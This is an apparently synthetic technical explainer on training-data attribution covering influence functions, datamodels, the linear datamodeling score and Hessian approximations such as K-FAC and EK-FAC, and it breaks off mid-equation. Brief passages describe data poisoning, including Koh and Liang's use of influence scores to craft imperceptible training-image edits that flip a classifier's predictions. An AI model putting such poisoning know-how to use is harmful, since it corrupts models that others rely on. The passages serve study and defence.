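# Training-Data Attribution: Influence Functions, Datamodels and Related Methods

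## What does it mean to trace a model's behavior to its training data?

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example, or group of examples, contributed to a given behavior of a machine-learning model. The behavior might be one misread X-ray, one sentence from a chatbot, or accuracy on a whole test set. Developers use these estimates to find mislabeled or planted data and to decide what to train on next, and some researchers want to use them to pay the people whose work a model learned from. The subject is older than deep learning. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) traces it to statisticians who studied how far a single outlier could shift a fitted line. An outlier can shift an ordinary least-squares line by any amount.

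A neural network computes its output from its input using adjustable numbers called parameters (θ). A large language model has billions of them. It generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, by assigning a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures how badly the model predicts an example. For language models, it is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 5% gives a loss of 3.0. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss would change with a small increase in each parameter.

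Training starts from random parameters and adjusts them in many small steps. Each step takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient of their loss, and moves the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Engineers save copies of the parameters during training, called checkpoints. Language models usually go through pretraining, a very long run over a broad collection of text, and then fine-tuning, a shorter run on a smaller set that shapes how they respond. Because each step starts from the parameters the previous step produced, every final parameter reflects a great many examples, and no part of the model comes from just one.

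### What to explain and what to credit

*A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu et al., 2025) breaks every attribution into three choices: which behavior to explain, which pieces of training data can receive credit, and what counts as a contribution.

To explain a behavior, one must first express it as a single number, called the measurement and written f. The query is the test input or model output that one wants to trace to training data, and the measurement is usually the loss on that query. The loss is convenient, but it can be a poor proxy for the behavior. For example, no obvious number captures whether a chatbot misled a user, and the loss on the misleading reply also reflects the reply's grammar and length.

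Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, tested how much the choice matters. They used a logistic regression that classifies small pictures of clothing, which is simple enough for the effects to be computed exactly. They kept the change to training fixed and varied only the measurement. Ranking the training examples by their effect on the loss gave a significantly different order from ranking them by their effect on the logit, the raw score for a class before the model converts scores to probabilities. Both rankings were exact, so approximation error did not cause the difference.

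An attribution method gives each unit of training data an influence score for the query. The unit is usually a whole training example, which for a language model means a passage or document. It can also be a single token, a group of examples such as one author's books, or an entire domain such as all the computer code in the training set. A proponent is an example whose presence strengthens the behavior, and an opponent is one whose presence weakens it.

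### What counts as a contribution

Most definitions of contribution compare the real model with one that a different training set would have produced. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, have a compact way to write such comparisons. Take a pool of possible training examples and give each a weight, 1 if training includes it and 0 if training leaves it out. The measurement then becomes a function of the weights, f(w), and different questions about the data become different changes to w:

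| Question | Change in the weights |
|---|---|
| What if example i had been absent? | The weight of i goes from 1 to 0 |
| What if a whole group had been absent? | The weights of all its members go from 1 to 0 together |
| What if training had also included example k? | The weight of k goes from 0 to 1 |
| What if example i had counted slightly more? | The weight of i goes from 1 to 1 + ε, for a tiny ε |
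| What if example i had read differently? | The weight of i goes to 0 and that of the edited version goes to 1 |

Different practical problems correspond to different rows of this table. An author who wants their books out of a model is asking about removing a group of examples, a company shopping for data is asking about additions, and someone correcting a label is asking about changed content. Almost nobody needs to know the effect of giving an example slightly more weight in training. But that effect is by far the easiest to compute, because it requires a derivative and no retraining, and many methods for large models compute it and present the result as an estimate of the effect of removal.

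Giving an example extra weight can be a poor substitute for removing it, even when both effects are calculated exactly. In Li and colleagues' clothing experiment, the two exact effects ranked the examples differently. The joint effect of related examples is also often larger than the sum of their separate effects, according to Hammoudeh and Lowd, so single-example scores may understate the effect of removing them all.

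Each question also has two versions, because training is partly random. The starting parameters and the order of the examples depend on a random seed, and the same data with another seed gives a somewhat different model. "What if this example had been absent?" can therefore refer to the model at hand, with its seed held fixed, or to the average model that the same procedure would produce. Ilyas and Engstrom make the difference precise by splitting the expected squared error of any prediction f̂(w):

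$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(w)-f(w))^2\big]=\big(\hat f(w)-\mathbb{E}[f(w)]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}[f(w)]$$

The variance comes from the seed alone, so no attribution to data can reduce it. Fixing the seed removes it, so a perfect answer about one particular model is possible in principle. An investigator asking why a deployed system gave a dangerous reply wants that answer. An attacker who plants poisoned examples in a public dataset cannot know the victim's seed, so they have to consider the average effect over seeds.

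### Causing an output and supporting it

Saying that an answer "comes from" a document can mean that the document supports the answer or that it helped produce it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen et al., 2023) calls the first kind of source corroborative and the second contributive. A corroborative source works like a citation, so it can be any document, including one the model never trained on, and it would support the same statement from any other model. A contributive source is always a training document.

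Their example is a model that gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometers. An astronomy page with that figure corroborates the answer whether or not the model was trained on it. The page contributed to the answer only if the model would have said something with a different meaning without it, such as "at least 3,000 kilometers". If the model would have said "3,475,000 meters" instead, the page did not contribute by this test, although the loss on the original wording might have changed considerably. Measurements of meaning and loss can therefore disagree even when both are causal.

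There is good experimental evidence that the text most relevant to a fact and the text that most influences a model's answer are often different. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) gave a language model with 8 billion parameters one further training step on a single sentence and recorded how much the probability of a correct factual answer rose. Sentences known to state the fact raised it by 0.52% on average. Sentences that their gradient-based method picked as influential raised it by 0.90%, though fewer of them stated the fact. The test adds a sentence at the end of training, so it gives little evidence of what would have happened if a sentence had been left out from the start. Chang and colleagues reserve "attribution" for finding text that states the fact and use "influence" for the causal effect, but most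 of the field uses "training-data attribution" for the causal question.

### Two copies of the same example

The simplest causal definition is the leave-one-out effect, the change in the measurement after removing one example and retraining the model. This definition can miss the influence of redundant examples. Suppose a classifier is right 50% of the time without either of two identical training examples, and 90% of the time with one or both. Removing either copy alone leaves accuracy at 90%, so each has a leave-one-out effect of zero, yet removing both lowers accuracy by 40 percentage points.

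Measuring the effect of adding each copy does not make the scores sum correctly. Each copy adds 40 points to a training set that lacks both, so the scores total 80, twice the 40 points that the pair adds together. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) warns of this kind of over-counting when a method scores examples individually and then selects the highest-scoring ones. Shapley values, which average an example's contribution over every order in which the examples might be added, would give each copy 20 points.

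Philosophers call this pattern overdetermination. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) cites the standard example, in which two shots hit a victim at once and either alone would have been fatal. Each zero is the correct effect of removing one example, but it would be a mistake to conclude from it that the example did not matter.

This also happens outside toy cases. In *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*, Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026) computed leave-one-out effects for a classifier that labels a point by a vote among its closest training points. Only three training points had a nonzero effect, and none did after the researchers duplicated every point. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves a general version for a model of data in which one member of a cluster is enough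 to cover it. In that model, every leave-one-out effect is zero if every cluster has at least two members.

Pretraining text is full of such clusters. For the most common facts in their study, Chang and colleagues counted at least 10,000 passages that mention both things the fact connects, so it seems unlikely that any single passage is necessary. An example's value depends on the rest of the training set, the learning algorithm and the measurement, so no example has a value of its own. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, regard this dependence as desirable.

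### The price of exact answers

When the leave-one-out effect is the right thing to know, the direct way to compute it for every example is to train the model n + 1 times, once on all n examples and once with each example left out. The pretraining set that Chang and colleagues used has 365 million passages, so this would take about 365 million pretraining runs of a model that is expensive to pretrain even once.

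Randomness in training multiplies the number of retraining runs needed to measure an example's effect. That effect is usually far smaller than the difference between two random seeds, and averaging over seeds reduces noise slowly, since a tenfold gain in precision takes a hundred times as many runs. If the loss on a query typically varies by 0.1 between seeds and the example's effect is 0.001, it takes about 10,000 runs to bring the uncertainty of an average down to the size of the effect. Measuring the effects of groups takes even more runs, because 1,000 examples already make 499,500 pairs. If all the retrained models are stored, however, they can be reused for new queries without further training.

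Researchers therefore estimate scores by cheaper means and check them against a modest number of real retrainings. The usual check is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS, which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced for comparing attribution methods. Draw m random subsets S₁, …, Sₘ of the training set, each containing the same fraction of it, say half. Train a model on each subset and record the measurement f(Sⱼ) for the query. Then predict each result by adding up the influence scores τᵢ of the examples in the subset, with scores signed so that a higher total predicts a higher measurement. The LDS is the rank correlation between results and predictions:

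$$\mathrm{LDS}=\rho\Big(\big\{f(S_j)\big\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \Big\{\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i\Big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big)$$

Here ρ is Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order of two lists. It is 1 when the orders match, near 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Researchers compute it for each query and report the average.

For a toy calculation, take four training examples with influence scores A = 4, B = 2, C = 1 and D = −3, and suppose that retraining on five subsets of two gave these results:

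| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Measurement after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 6 | 1 | 2.1 | 2 |
| A, C | 5 | 2 | 2.4 | 1 |
| B, C | 3 | 3 | 0.9 | 4 |
| A, D | 1 | 4 | 1.2 | 3 |
| C, D | −2 | 5 | 0.3 | 5 |

Four ranks are off by one, so the squared differences add up to 4. Spearman's formula for five items gives 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.8. Multiplying every influence score by ten would still give 0.8. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes that a rank correlation does not measure whether the predicted changes are the right size.

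Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, call the LDS a standard metric of the field and define its target as the expected result over training randomness. Researchers estimate this by retraining on each subset with several seeds and averaging the results. The experiments in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) used 100 subsets; training on each with five seeds would take 500 runs. The number of runs does not have to grow with the size of the training set, so the check is practical for small models, but 500 pretraining runs are infeasible for a large language model.

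### The families of methods

Influence functions use gradients and the curvature of the loss to estimate the effect of a small change in a training example's weight, and TRAK is a variant that uses compressed gradients. Other methods follow an example's effect through the checkpoints or steps of the training run. Datamodels are simple functions that researchers fit to the results of many retrainings, while Shapley values and related methods average an example's contribution over many possible training sets. The methods that need the least computation only measure similarity, in shared words or in a model's internal representation of the text. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 gradient-based and similarity-based methods on seven fine-tuned language models. Training-data scores agreed moderately between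 methods that use the same kind of information and little between methods that use different kinds.

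## How do influence functions estimate an example's effect without retraining?

Influence functions come from statistical work of the 1970s. The jackknife, the usual tool for measuring an estimate's uncertainty, leaves out one observation at a time, recomputes the estimate, and uses the differences to estimate its variance and bias. In *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, Louis Jaeckel (1972) proposed slightly reducing the observation's weight instead. As the reduction shrinks to zero, the ratio of the change in the estimate to the change in weight approaches a derivative, which often has a simple formula. For a weighted mean M, the derivative with respect to the weight of observation x is (x − M) divided by the total weight.

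Frank Hampel worked on robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few bad observations cannot ruin. In *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, Hampel (1974) used essentially the same derivative to study how sensitive an estimator is to small changes in the data. The influence curve plots that derivative against the value of an observation. For the mean, the curve is a straight line, so an observation far enough away can move the mean by any amount. For the median, the curve is flat on either side, so one extreme value barely moves it. In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) state that methods based on Hampel's and Jaeckel's derivatives are identical.

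Dennis Cook's problem was deciding which points in a regression deserve suspicion. Analysts already looked at each point's residual, its distance from the fitted line, and at its leverage, which is high when its inputs are unusual. They had no good way to weigh one against the other. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, combined them into a single number, now known as Cook's distance:

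$$D_i=\frac{t_i^2}{p}\cdot\frac{h_i}{1-h_i}$$

Here tᵢ is the residual divided by its standard error, p is the number of coefficients, and hᵢ is the leverage, between 0 and 1. The resulting distance measures how far deleting point i would move the coefficients. In a dataset relating employment to six economic variables from 1947 to 1962, the year 1951 had the largest distance, although 1956 had the largest standardized residual and 1962 the highest leverage. Cook did not have to refit the regression for each deletion because least squares has an exact formula for the effect of deleting a point, which most other models lack.

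### The derivation

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the idea to modern machine learning. Suppose training finds the parameters θ̂ that minimize the average loss over n examples:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(z_i,\theta)$$

Suppose we add a weight ε to the loss of one example, z, and let θ̂(ε) be the parameters that minimize L(θ) + ε ℓ(z, θ). Each example already has a weight of 1/n in the average, so setting ε to −1/n removes z.

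The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every ε

$$\nabla L(\hat\theta(\varepsilon))+\varepsilon\,\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta(\varepsilon))=0$$

Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon}+\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)$$

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L, which describes how the loss curves around θ̂. The implicit function theorem justifies the differentiation: if H is invertible, the minimum moves smoothly as ε changes. The chain rule then turns the movement of the parameters into a change in the measurement f:

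$$\frac{df}{d\varepsilon}=-\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)$$

Multiplying this rate by ε = −1/n gives the predicted effect of removing z:

$$f(\hat\theta_{-z})-f(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)$$

Every term on the right-hand side can be computed from the trained model. H⁻¹ is the same for every training example and query, and the predicted effect of removing a group of examples is the sum of the predicted effects of removing each one. For a model with millions of parameters, H is too large to invert directly, so researchers approximate the product of H⁻¹ with a gradient.

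The derivation assumes that the loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), and that H has only positive eigenvalues. It also assumes that training reached the exact minimum, that f is differentiable, and that removing one example is a small enough change for a straight line to approximate its effect well. Under these assumptions, every random seed leads to the same final model, so the effect on this model equals the average effect over seeds. A neural network's loss is not convex, and training usually doesn't reach an exact minimum.

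From here on, a positive influence score means that removing the example would raise the measurement. Examples with positive scores are therefore proponents if the measurement is the loss on a query, and opponents if it is the probability of an answer. The LDS adds up scores for examples that are present, so it needs the opposite sign. Sign conventions differ between publications. Koh and Liang, and Zhu and Cangelosi in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025), define influence as the effect of extra weight, so in their papers a helpful example has a negative score. Some publications, including *Under the Influence* (2026), also drop the factor 1/n, which does not affect the ranking because it is the same for every example.

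### A mean of four numbers

The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is 4. It is also the θ that minimizes the average of the squared loss ½(x − θ)², so the formula applies. Let the measurement f be θ, so that ∇f is 1. The Hessian is also 1, and the gradient of the loss on the number 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. The formula predicts that removing 10 will change the mean by ¼ × (−6) = −1.5. The actual change is −2, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

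If the number 10 has weight w and the others keep weight 1, the mean is (6 + 10w)/(3 + w), and its slope with respect to w is 24/(3 + w)². The slope rises from 1.5 at w = 1 to about 2.67 at w = 0. As 10 loses weight, it lies farther from the mean and the total weight gets smaller, so each further reduction moves the mean more. The influence function uses the slope at w = 1 for the whole reduction, so its estimate is 0.5 too small.

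One step of Newton's method, which jumps to the minimum of a quadratic approximation of the loss, corrects this by using only the remaining examples' curvature. The losses on the three remaining numbers have a total curvature of 3, so the estimate becomes −6/3 = −2. This is exact because squared loss is quadratic. In linear regression, the correction is the same as dividing the influence estimate by 1 − hᵢ, where hᵢ is the leverage in Cook's formula. Each of the four numbers has a leverage of ¼ in their mean, so the corrected estimate is −1.5 divided by ¾, or −2.

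For a mean of 1,000 numbers, the same error would be only 0.1%. But in ordinary regression, the leverages of the n examples add up to the number of parameters, p, so the average leverage is p/n and the error grows as models get larger relative to their data. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, tested the leverage correction on logistic regression, a convex classifier, using five image, text and audio datasets. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, retrained, and compared the actual effects with the predicted ones. Influence functions usually underestimated the effects, while the corrected version came close in nearly every case.

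*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) theoretically analyzes logistic regression on random Gaussian inputs, with far more examples than parameters. When the number of parameters d is much larger than the number of removed examples k, the influence function's typical error is about √(d/k) times the Newton step's, ignoring logarithmic factors. The Newton step takes more computation because it needs a new inverse Hessian for every group. Influence functions also tend to predict the pattern of changes better than their size, and the LDS does not measure size.

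The formula also treats f as linear in θ, which adds a separate approximation. Suppose f is the loss on a query with the value 3, given by ½(3 − θ)². This loss is 0.5 when the mean is 4. The formula predicts that removing 10 will change it by −1.5, to −1, which is impossible for a squared error. The true change is zero, because the mean moves from 4 to 2, and both are one unit from 3.

### Why the inverse Hessian matters

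A simpler score, which takes less compute, would leave out H⁻¹ and use the inner product of the two gradients. If the measurement is a loss, this inner product indicates whether a small gradient step that lowers the loss on the training example would also lower it on the query. It doesn't account for how the other training examples constrain the parameters.

The Hessian H describes how the average training loss curves in each direction. The curve is steep in directions where the training data tightly constrain the parameters, and gentle where they barely do. Multiplying a gradient by H⁻¹ shrinks its components in steep directions relative to those in gentle ones. For example, a model might have two parameters, with curvatures of 100 and 1. If the query's gradient is (1, 1), training example A's is (10, 0) and example B's is (0, 1), the plain inner products with the query are 10 for A and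 1 for B. Dividing by the curvature changes them to 0.1 and 1. Removing B would have ten times the effect of removing A, because the rest of the data tightly constrain the first parameter even without A.

Koh and Liang compared estimates with and without the inverse Hessian on a logistic regression that classifies handwritten digits as 1s or 7s. Without the inverse Hessian, every training 7 appeared to help the model recognize a given test 7, and every training 1 appeared to hurt, because pixel values are never negative and so the inner product of two images can't be either. Many training 7s appeared harmful under the full formula.

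### What Koh and Liang found

Koh and Liang tested the formula against real removals, using a logistic regression trained on 55,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits. They picked a test image that the model got wrong, took the 500 training images with the largest influence scores in either direction, and retrained without each one in turn. The predicted and actual changes in the test loss matched closely. This model fits the setting the theory describes, since it is convex and has only 7,840 parameters.

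They then tried a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of the data. Training had not converged after 500,000 steps and the Hessian had negative eigenvalues, so they added a small multiple of the identity matrix, called damping, to make it safely invertible. For the 100 most influential images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86. That is a good result for a model that breaks the assumptions, but the test was less demanding than retraining from scratch. After each removal, they continued training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps, so the experiment measured how this particular model responds to losing an example late in training.

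The scores have also helped trace a model's errors to its training data. Koh and Liang trained a model to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital, after removing 20 of the 24 young children from the training data. Three of the remaining four had been readmitted, and the model misclassified many children in the test set. The coefficient for being a child did not stand out, since 14 of the 127 features had larger ones. But for one misclassified child, the four training children had scores 30 to 40 times as large as those of the next most influential patients.

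Another experiment used the scores to attack a classifier of dogs and fish. Only the final layer of the network was trainable, so the problem was again a logistic regression. The formula can also estimate the effect of replacing a training example with an edited version, using the difference between the two versions' loss gradients. Koh and Liang used this to find imperceptible changes to training images, and retrained the model after each round of changes. Altering one of the 1,800 training images, chosen separately for each test image, flipped the model's predictions for 57% of the 591 test images it had classified correctly. Altering ten flipped all but one. Koh and Liang also used each example's influence on its own loss to find mislabeled emails.

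### Why well-fitted examples score low

The formula includes the training example's gradient as a factor, so it tends to assign less influence to examples the model already fits well, which have small gradients. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this a low-loss penalty. In logistic regression, the gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. With the same inputs, an example at p = 0.1 therefore has a gradient 90 times as large as one at p = 0.99.

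The low score correctly predicts the effect of removing the example. If an example's gradient is exactly zero, the remaining gradients still add up to zero without it, so the minimum doesn't move. The example may be redundant because the model can learn the same thing from other examples, such as identical copies. But the ranking can be unhelpful for explaining why the model gave an answer, because the top examples can be outliers and labeling mistakes, and are often much the same for different queries.

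Barshan and colleagues proposed dividing each score by a measure of how much the example affects the model as a whole. Writing Iᵢ for the influence of example i on the query, gᵢ for the gradient of its loss, and Iᵢᵢ for its self-influence, the influence on its own loss, the two versions are

$$\frac{I_i}{\lVert H^{-1}g_i\rVert}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{I_i}{\sqrt{I_{ii}}}$$

The first finds the example that would change the query's loss most for a fixed amount of movement in the parameters. The second instead fixes the expected squared change in the model's losses. Like cosine similarity, both score an example by whether it moves the model in the relevant direction, regardless of the size of the move.

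On 10,000 MNIST test images, ordinary influence functions picked only 2,704 different training images as the top proponent, and the model gave those images' correct labels an average probability of 0.17. The first normalized version picked 8,582 different images, with an average probability of 0.93. In a model that classifies surnames by language, the top proponents for the Russian name Vasyukov under ordinary influence functions were Russian names that the model misclassified as Japanese. After normalization, they were names such as Gasyukov and Tzarakov.

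Barshan and colleagues also retrained without the top proponent for each of 100 test images. Removing the image ranked first by ordinary influence raised the test loss by 0.0106 on average, against 0.0084 for the first normalized version, but it moved the parameters about ten times as far. The normalized choices thus had about 80% of the effect on the query with far less disturbance elsewhere. However, because normalization divides each example's score by a different number, the scores no longer predict the size of a removal's effect, and their sum does not estimate the effect of removing a whole group. Someone debugging a dataset may also prefer the original ranking, since the outliers and mistakes that normalization pushes down are often what they are looking for.

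## How are influence functions computed for very large models?

Two parts of the influence formula take a lot of computation. One is the inverse of the Hessian, H. H has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with p parameters it has p² entries, and inverting it takes on the order of p³ operations. One layer of a language model might multiply its input by a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix. That matrix has 16.8 million weights, so its block of the Hessian has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, which would fill 1.1 petabytes at four bytes each. Large models have hundreds of such matrices.

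The other large computation is finding the gradient of every training example. According to *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024), this takes about as much work as one pass of training over the data, which often costs more than a million dollars for a large language model. One gradient of a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes, so nobody can store them all, and a method that uses full gradients has to compute them again for each new batch of queries.

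### Solving for the product

The formula ∇fᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ can be computed without forming H⁻¹. For each query, one can solve Hx = ∇f once to get x = H⁻¹∇f, which is called an inverse-Hessian-vector product and has only p entries. One then takes the inner product of x with each training gradient.

Iterative solvers can find x if they can multiply H by any vector v, and this is possible without ever forming H. The product is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction v:

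$$Hv=\frac{d}{dt}\nabla L(\theta+tv)\Big|_{t=0}$$

Computing it takes somewhat more work than computing a gradient, and the memory needed grows with p instead of p².

Conjugate gradients is the usual solver for large equations of this kind. It minimizes ½xᵀHx − xᵀ∇f, choosing each step so that it does not undo the progress of earlier ones. Choosing steps this way requires accurate Hessian-vector products, so each step needs a pass over the whole training set. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) note in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that the method works poorly with the noisy products computed from small batches.

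Koh and Liang used LiSSA, an algorithm that works with batches. It relies on the matrix version of the geometric series 1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …, with a step size α that is small enough for the series to converge:

$$H^{-1}v=\alpha\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}(I-\alpha H)^j\,v$$

Each further term takes one more Hessian-vector product, and the series converges slowly in directions where the loss curves gently. In the earlier two-parameter model, the curvatures are 100 and 1. A step size of 0.01 suits the steep direction, where the first term is already exact. In the gentle direction, each term removes only 1% of the remaining error, so getting within 1% of the answer takes about 460 terms. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) reports that accurate results for real networks often take thousands of steps, and the solver has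 to start again for every query. The step size is also hard to choose. Across four of Wang and colleagues' tasks, the best value ranged from 0.01 to 1.

Arnoldi iteration does most of its computation once per model. It repeatedly multiplies a starting vector by H and uses the results to find a small set of directions with large eigenvalues. Inverting H within those directions only requires dividing by each eigenvalue. In 2022, Andrea Schioppa and colleagues used this method on image models with 300 million parameters, the largest analyzed with influence functions up to then, according to Grosse and colleagues. However, each direction is a vector with as many entries as the model has parameters, which takes 32 gigabytes for 8 billion parameters, so only a few fit in memory. Choe and colleagues ran out of memory when they tried the method on models with over a billion parameters. Arnoldi iteration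 also discards the directions with small eigenvalues, which the inverse Hessian amplifies most.

### The Gauss-Newton matrix and damping

A neural network's Hessian often has negative eigenvalues, and in those directions the terms of the LiSSA series grow without limit. Researchers therefore usually replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix, G. The loss depends on the parameters only through the network's outputs, so differentiating it twice gives two parts, H = G + R:

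$$G=\frac1n\sum_i J_i^\top C_i J_i,\qquad R=\frac1n\sum_i\sum_k g_{ik}\,\nabla^2 y_{ik}$$

Here Jᵢ contains the derivatives of the outputs on example i with respect to the parameters, and Cᵢ is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. In R, yᵢₖ is the k-th output and gᵢₖ is the slope of the loss with respect to it. G is the Hessian the loss would have if the model's outputs were linear in its parameters. The usual losses are convex in the outputs, so G never has negative eigenvalues. As the model comes to fit every training example well, the slopes gᵢₖ shrink toward zero, and so does R.

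G can still have eigenvalues of zero, which make it impossible to invert. Damping adds λI to G, so the inverse multiplies a direction with curvature σ by 1/(σ + λ) instead of 1/σ. This barely affects directions with curvature far above λ. Directions with curvature far below λ are all multiplied by close to 1/λ, instead of by a much larger number. Grosse and colleagues set λ in each layer to a tenth of the average eigenvalue. Damping has the same effect as a penalty on moving away from the trained parameters, so it also changes what the formula estimates.

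### From K-FAC to EK-FAC

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or K-FAC, approximates G using matrices small enough to invert directly. James Martens and Roger Grosse developed it in 2015 to speed up training. It relies on two simplifying assumptions.

K-FAC first treats layers as independent, setting every entry of G that links weights in different layers to zero. This leaves one block per layer, and each block can be inverted separately.

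The second assumption shrinks the blocks. A layer multiplies its input a by a weight matrix W to give s = Wa. If b is the gradient with respect to s, the gradient with respect to W is baᵀ, so the derivative for each weight is one entry of a times one entry of b. Written as a single long vector, this is the Kronecker product a ⊗ b, which multiplies every entry of a by every entry of b. The layer's block of G is then

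$$G_\ell=\mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top\otimes bb^\top\big]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top\big]\otimes\mathbb{E}\big[bb^\top\big]=A\otimes S$$

For a language model, the first expression equals G when b is computed for tokens sampled from the model's predictions instead of the real next tokens. The approximation treats a and b as statistically independent. In the 4,096 by 4,096 layer, A and S have 16.8 million entries each, so the approximation needs 33.6 million numbers instead of 2.8 × 10¹⁴. The inverse of A ⊗ S is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, so if V is the query's gradient for this layer, arranged in the same shape as W, the inverse-Hessian-vector product is S⁻¹VA⁻¹.

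The independence assumption can make the curvature estimate badly wrong. Suppose a layer has a single weight, and that a and b are each 2 on half of the tokens and 0 on the rest. The averages of a² and b² are both 2, so K-FAC estimates the curvature as their product, 4. The true value is 8 if a and b are nonzero on the same tokens, and 0 if they are never nonzero together.

Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC, or EK-FAC, which Thomas George and colleagues introduced in 2018, fixes this particular error. K-FAC's eigenvectors are Kronecker products of the eigenvectors of A and S, and its eigenvalues are products of theirs, so just 8,192 numbers determine all 16.8 million eigenvalues of the layer's block. EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors but measures each eigenvalue directly:

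$$\Lambda_k=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big((Q_A\otimes Q_S)^\top(a\otimes b)\big)_k^2\Big]$$

Q_A and Q_S contain the eigenvectors of A and S, so Λₖ is the average squared gradient along the k-th direction. For the layer with one weight, this gives the correct 8 or 0. In larger layers the directions may be wrong, and EK-FAC does not correct them. The method also needs another pass over the data, and for a square layer its eigenvectors and eigenvalues take three times as much memory as the weights. Damping only requires adding λ to each Λₖ.

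Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC on language models with up to 52 billion parameters. These models apply the same weights to every token, so the gradient for a passage is a sum over its tokens. The researchers fitted A and S as if the tokens were independent, then measured the eigenvalues with the summed gradients. They analyzed only the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the weights, and treated the attention layers, which move information between tokens, as fixed.

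"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" (Grosse et al., 2023) tests influence scores without retraining, which would have taken too much compute. It compares them with the results of a modified training problem that starts from the trained parameters and penalizes moving away from them. On small models and a language model with 810 million parameters, EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA, and both were more accurate than plain inner products of gradients. With several queries, EK-FAC was orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA, because once it has been fitted, each query needs only matrix multiplications.

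### Does closer curvature give better attribution?

A better approximation of H might not improve attribution, since the formula's other assumptions also fail for neural networks. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks small enough to compute the full Hessian, trained to recognize 8 by 8 pixel images of digits. They retrained about 5,000 times for each setting to measure the LDS. The full Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix did best, followed by Gauss-Newton with each layer treated separately, EK-FAC and K-FAC. The differences narrowed as training approached convergence.

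The step that cost the most accuracy depended on how long the network had trained. For a network with eight layers, this table divides the total fall in LDS between the full Hessian and K-FAC among the four steps:

| Approximation step | After 10 passes over the data | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| Treating layers as independent | 13% | 26% | 47% |
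| Kronecker factors with corrected eigenvalues (EK-FAC) | −2% | 30% | 9% |
| Dropping the eigenvalue correction (K-FAC) | 18% | 24% | 39% |

Early in training, most of the loss in attribution quality came from dropping R, which is large while the model still fits its data poorly. After 1,000 passes, the largest part came from ignoring the links between layers. Hong and colleagues also measured the error in the curvature, and its largest source was usually dropping the eigenvalue correction. In their abstract, they also attribute most of the loss in attribution quality to this step, but it accounts for at most 46% of the fall in LDS in any setting they break down. The correction is still worth using, but it doesn't reduce the errors from treating layers separately.

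Wang and colleagues' method, ASTRA, reduces all the errors that K-FAC's assumptions introduce. It starts from EK-FAC's answer and improves it with an iterative solver:

$$x\leftarrow x-\alpha\,(G_{\text{EK-FAC}}+\lambda I)^{-1}\big[(G+\lambda I)x-\nabla f\big]$$

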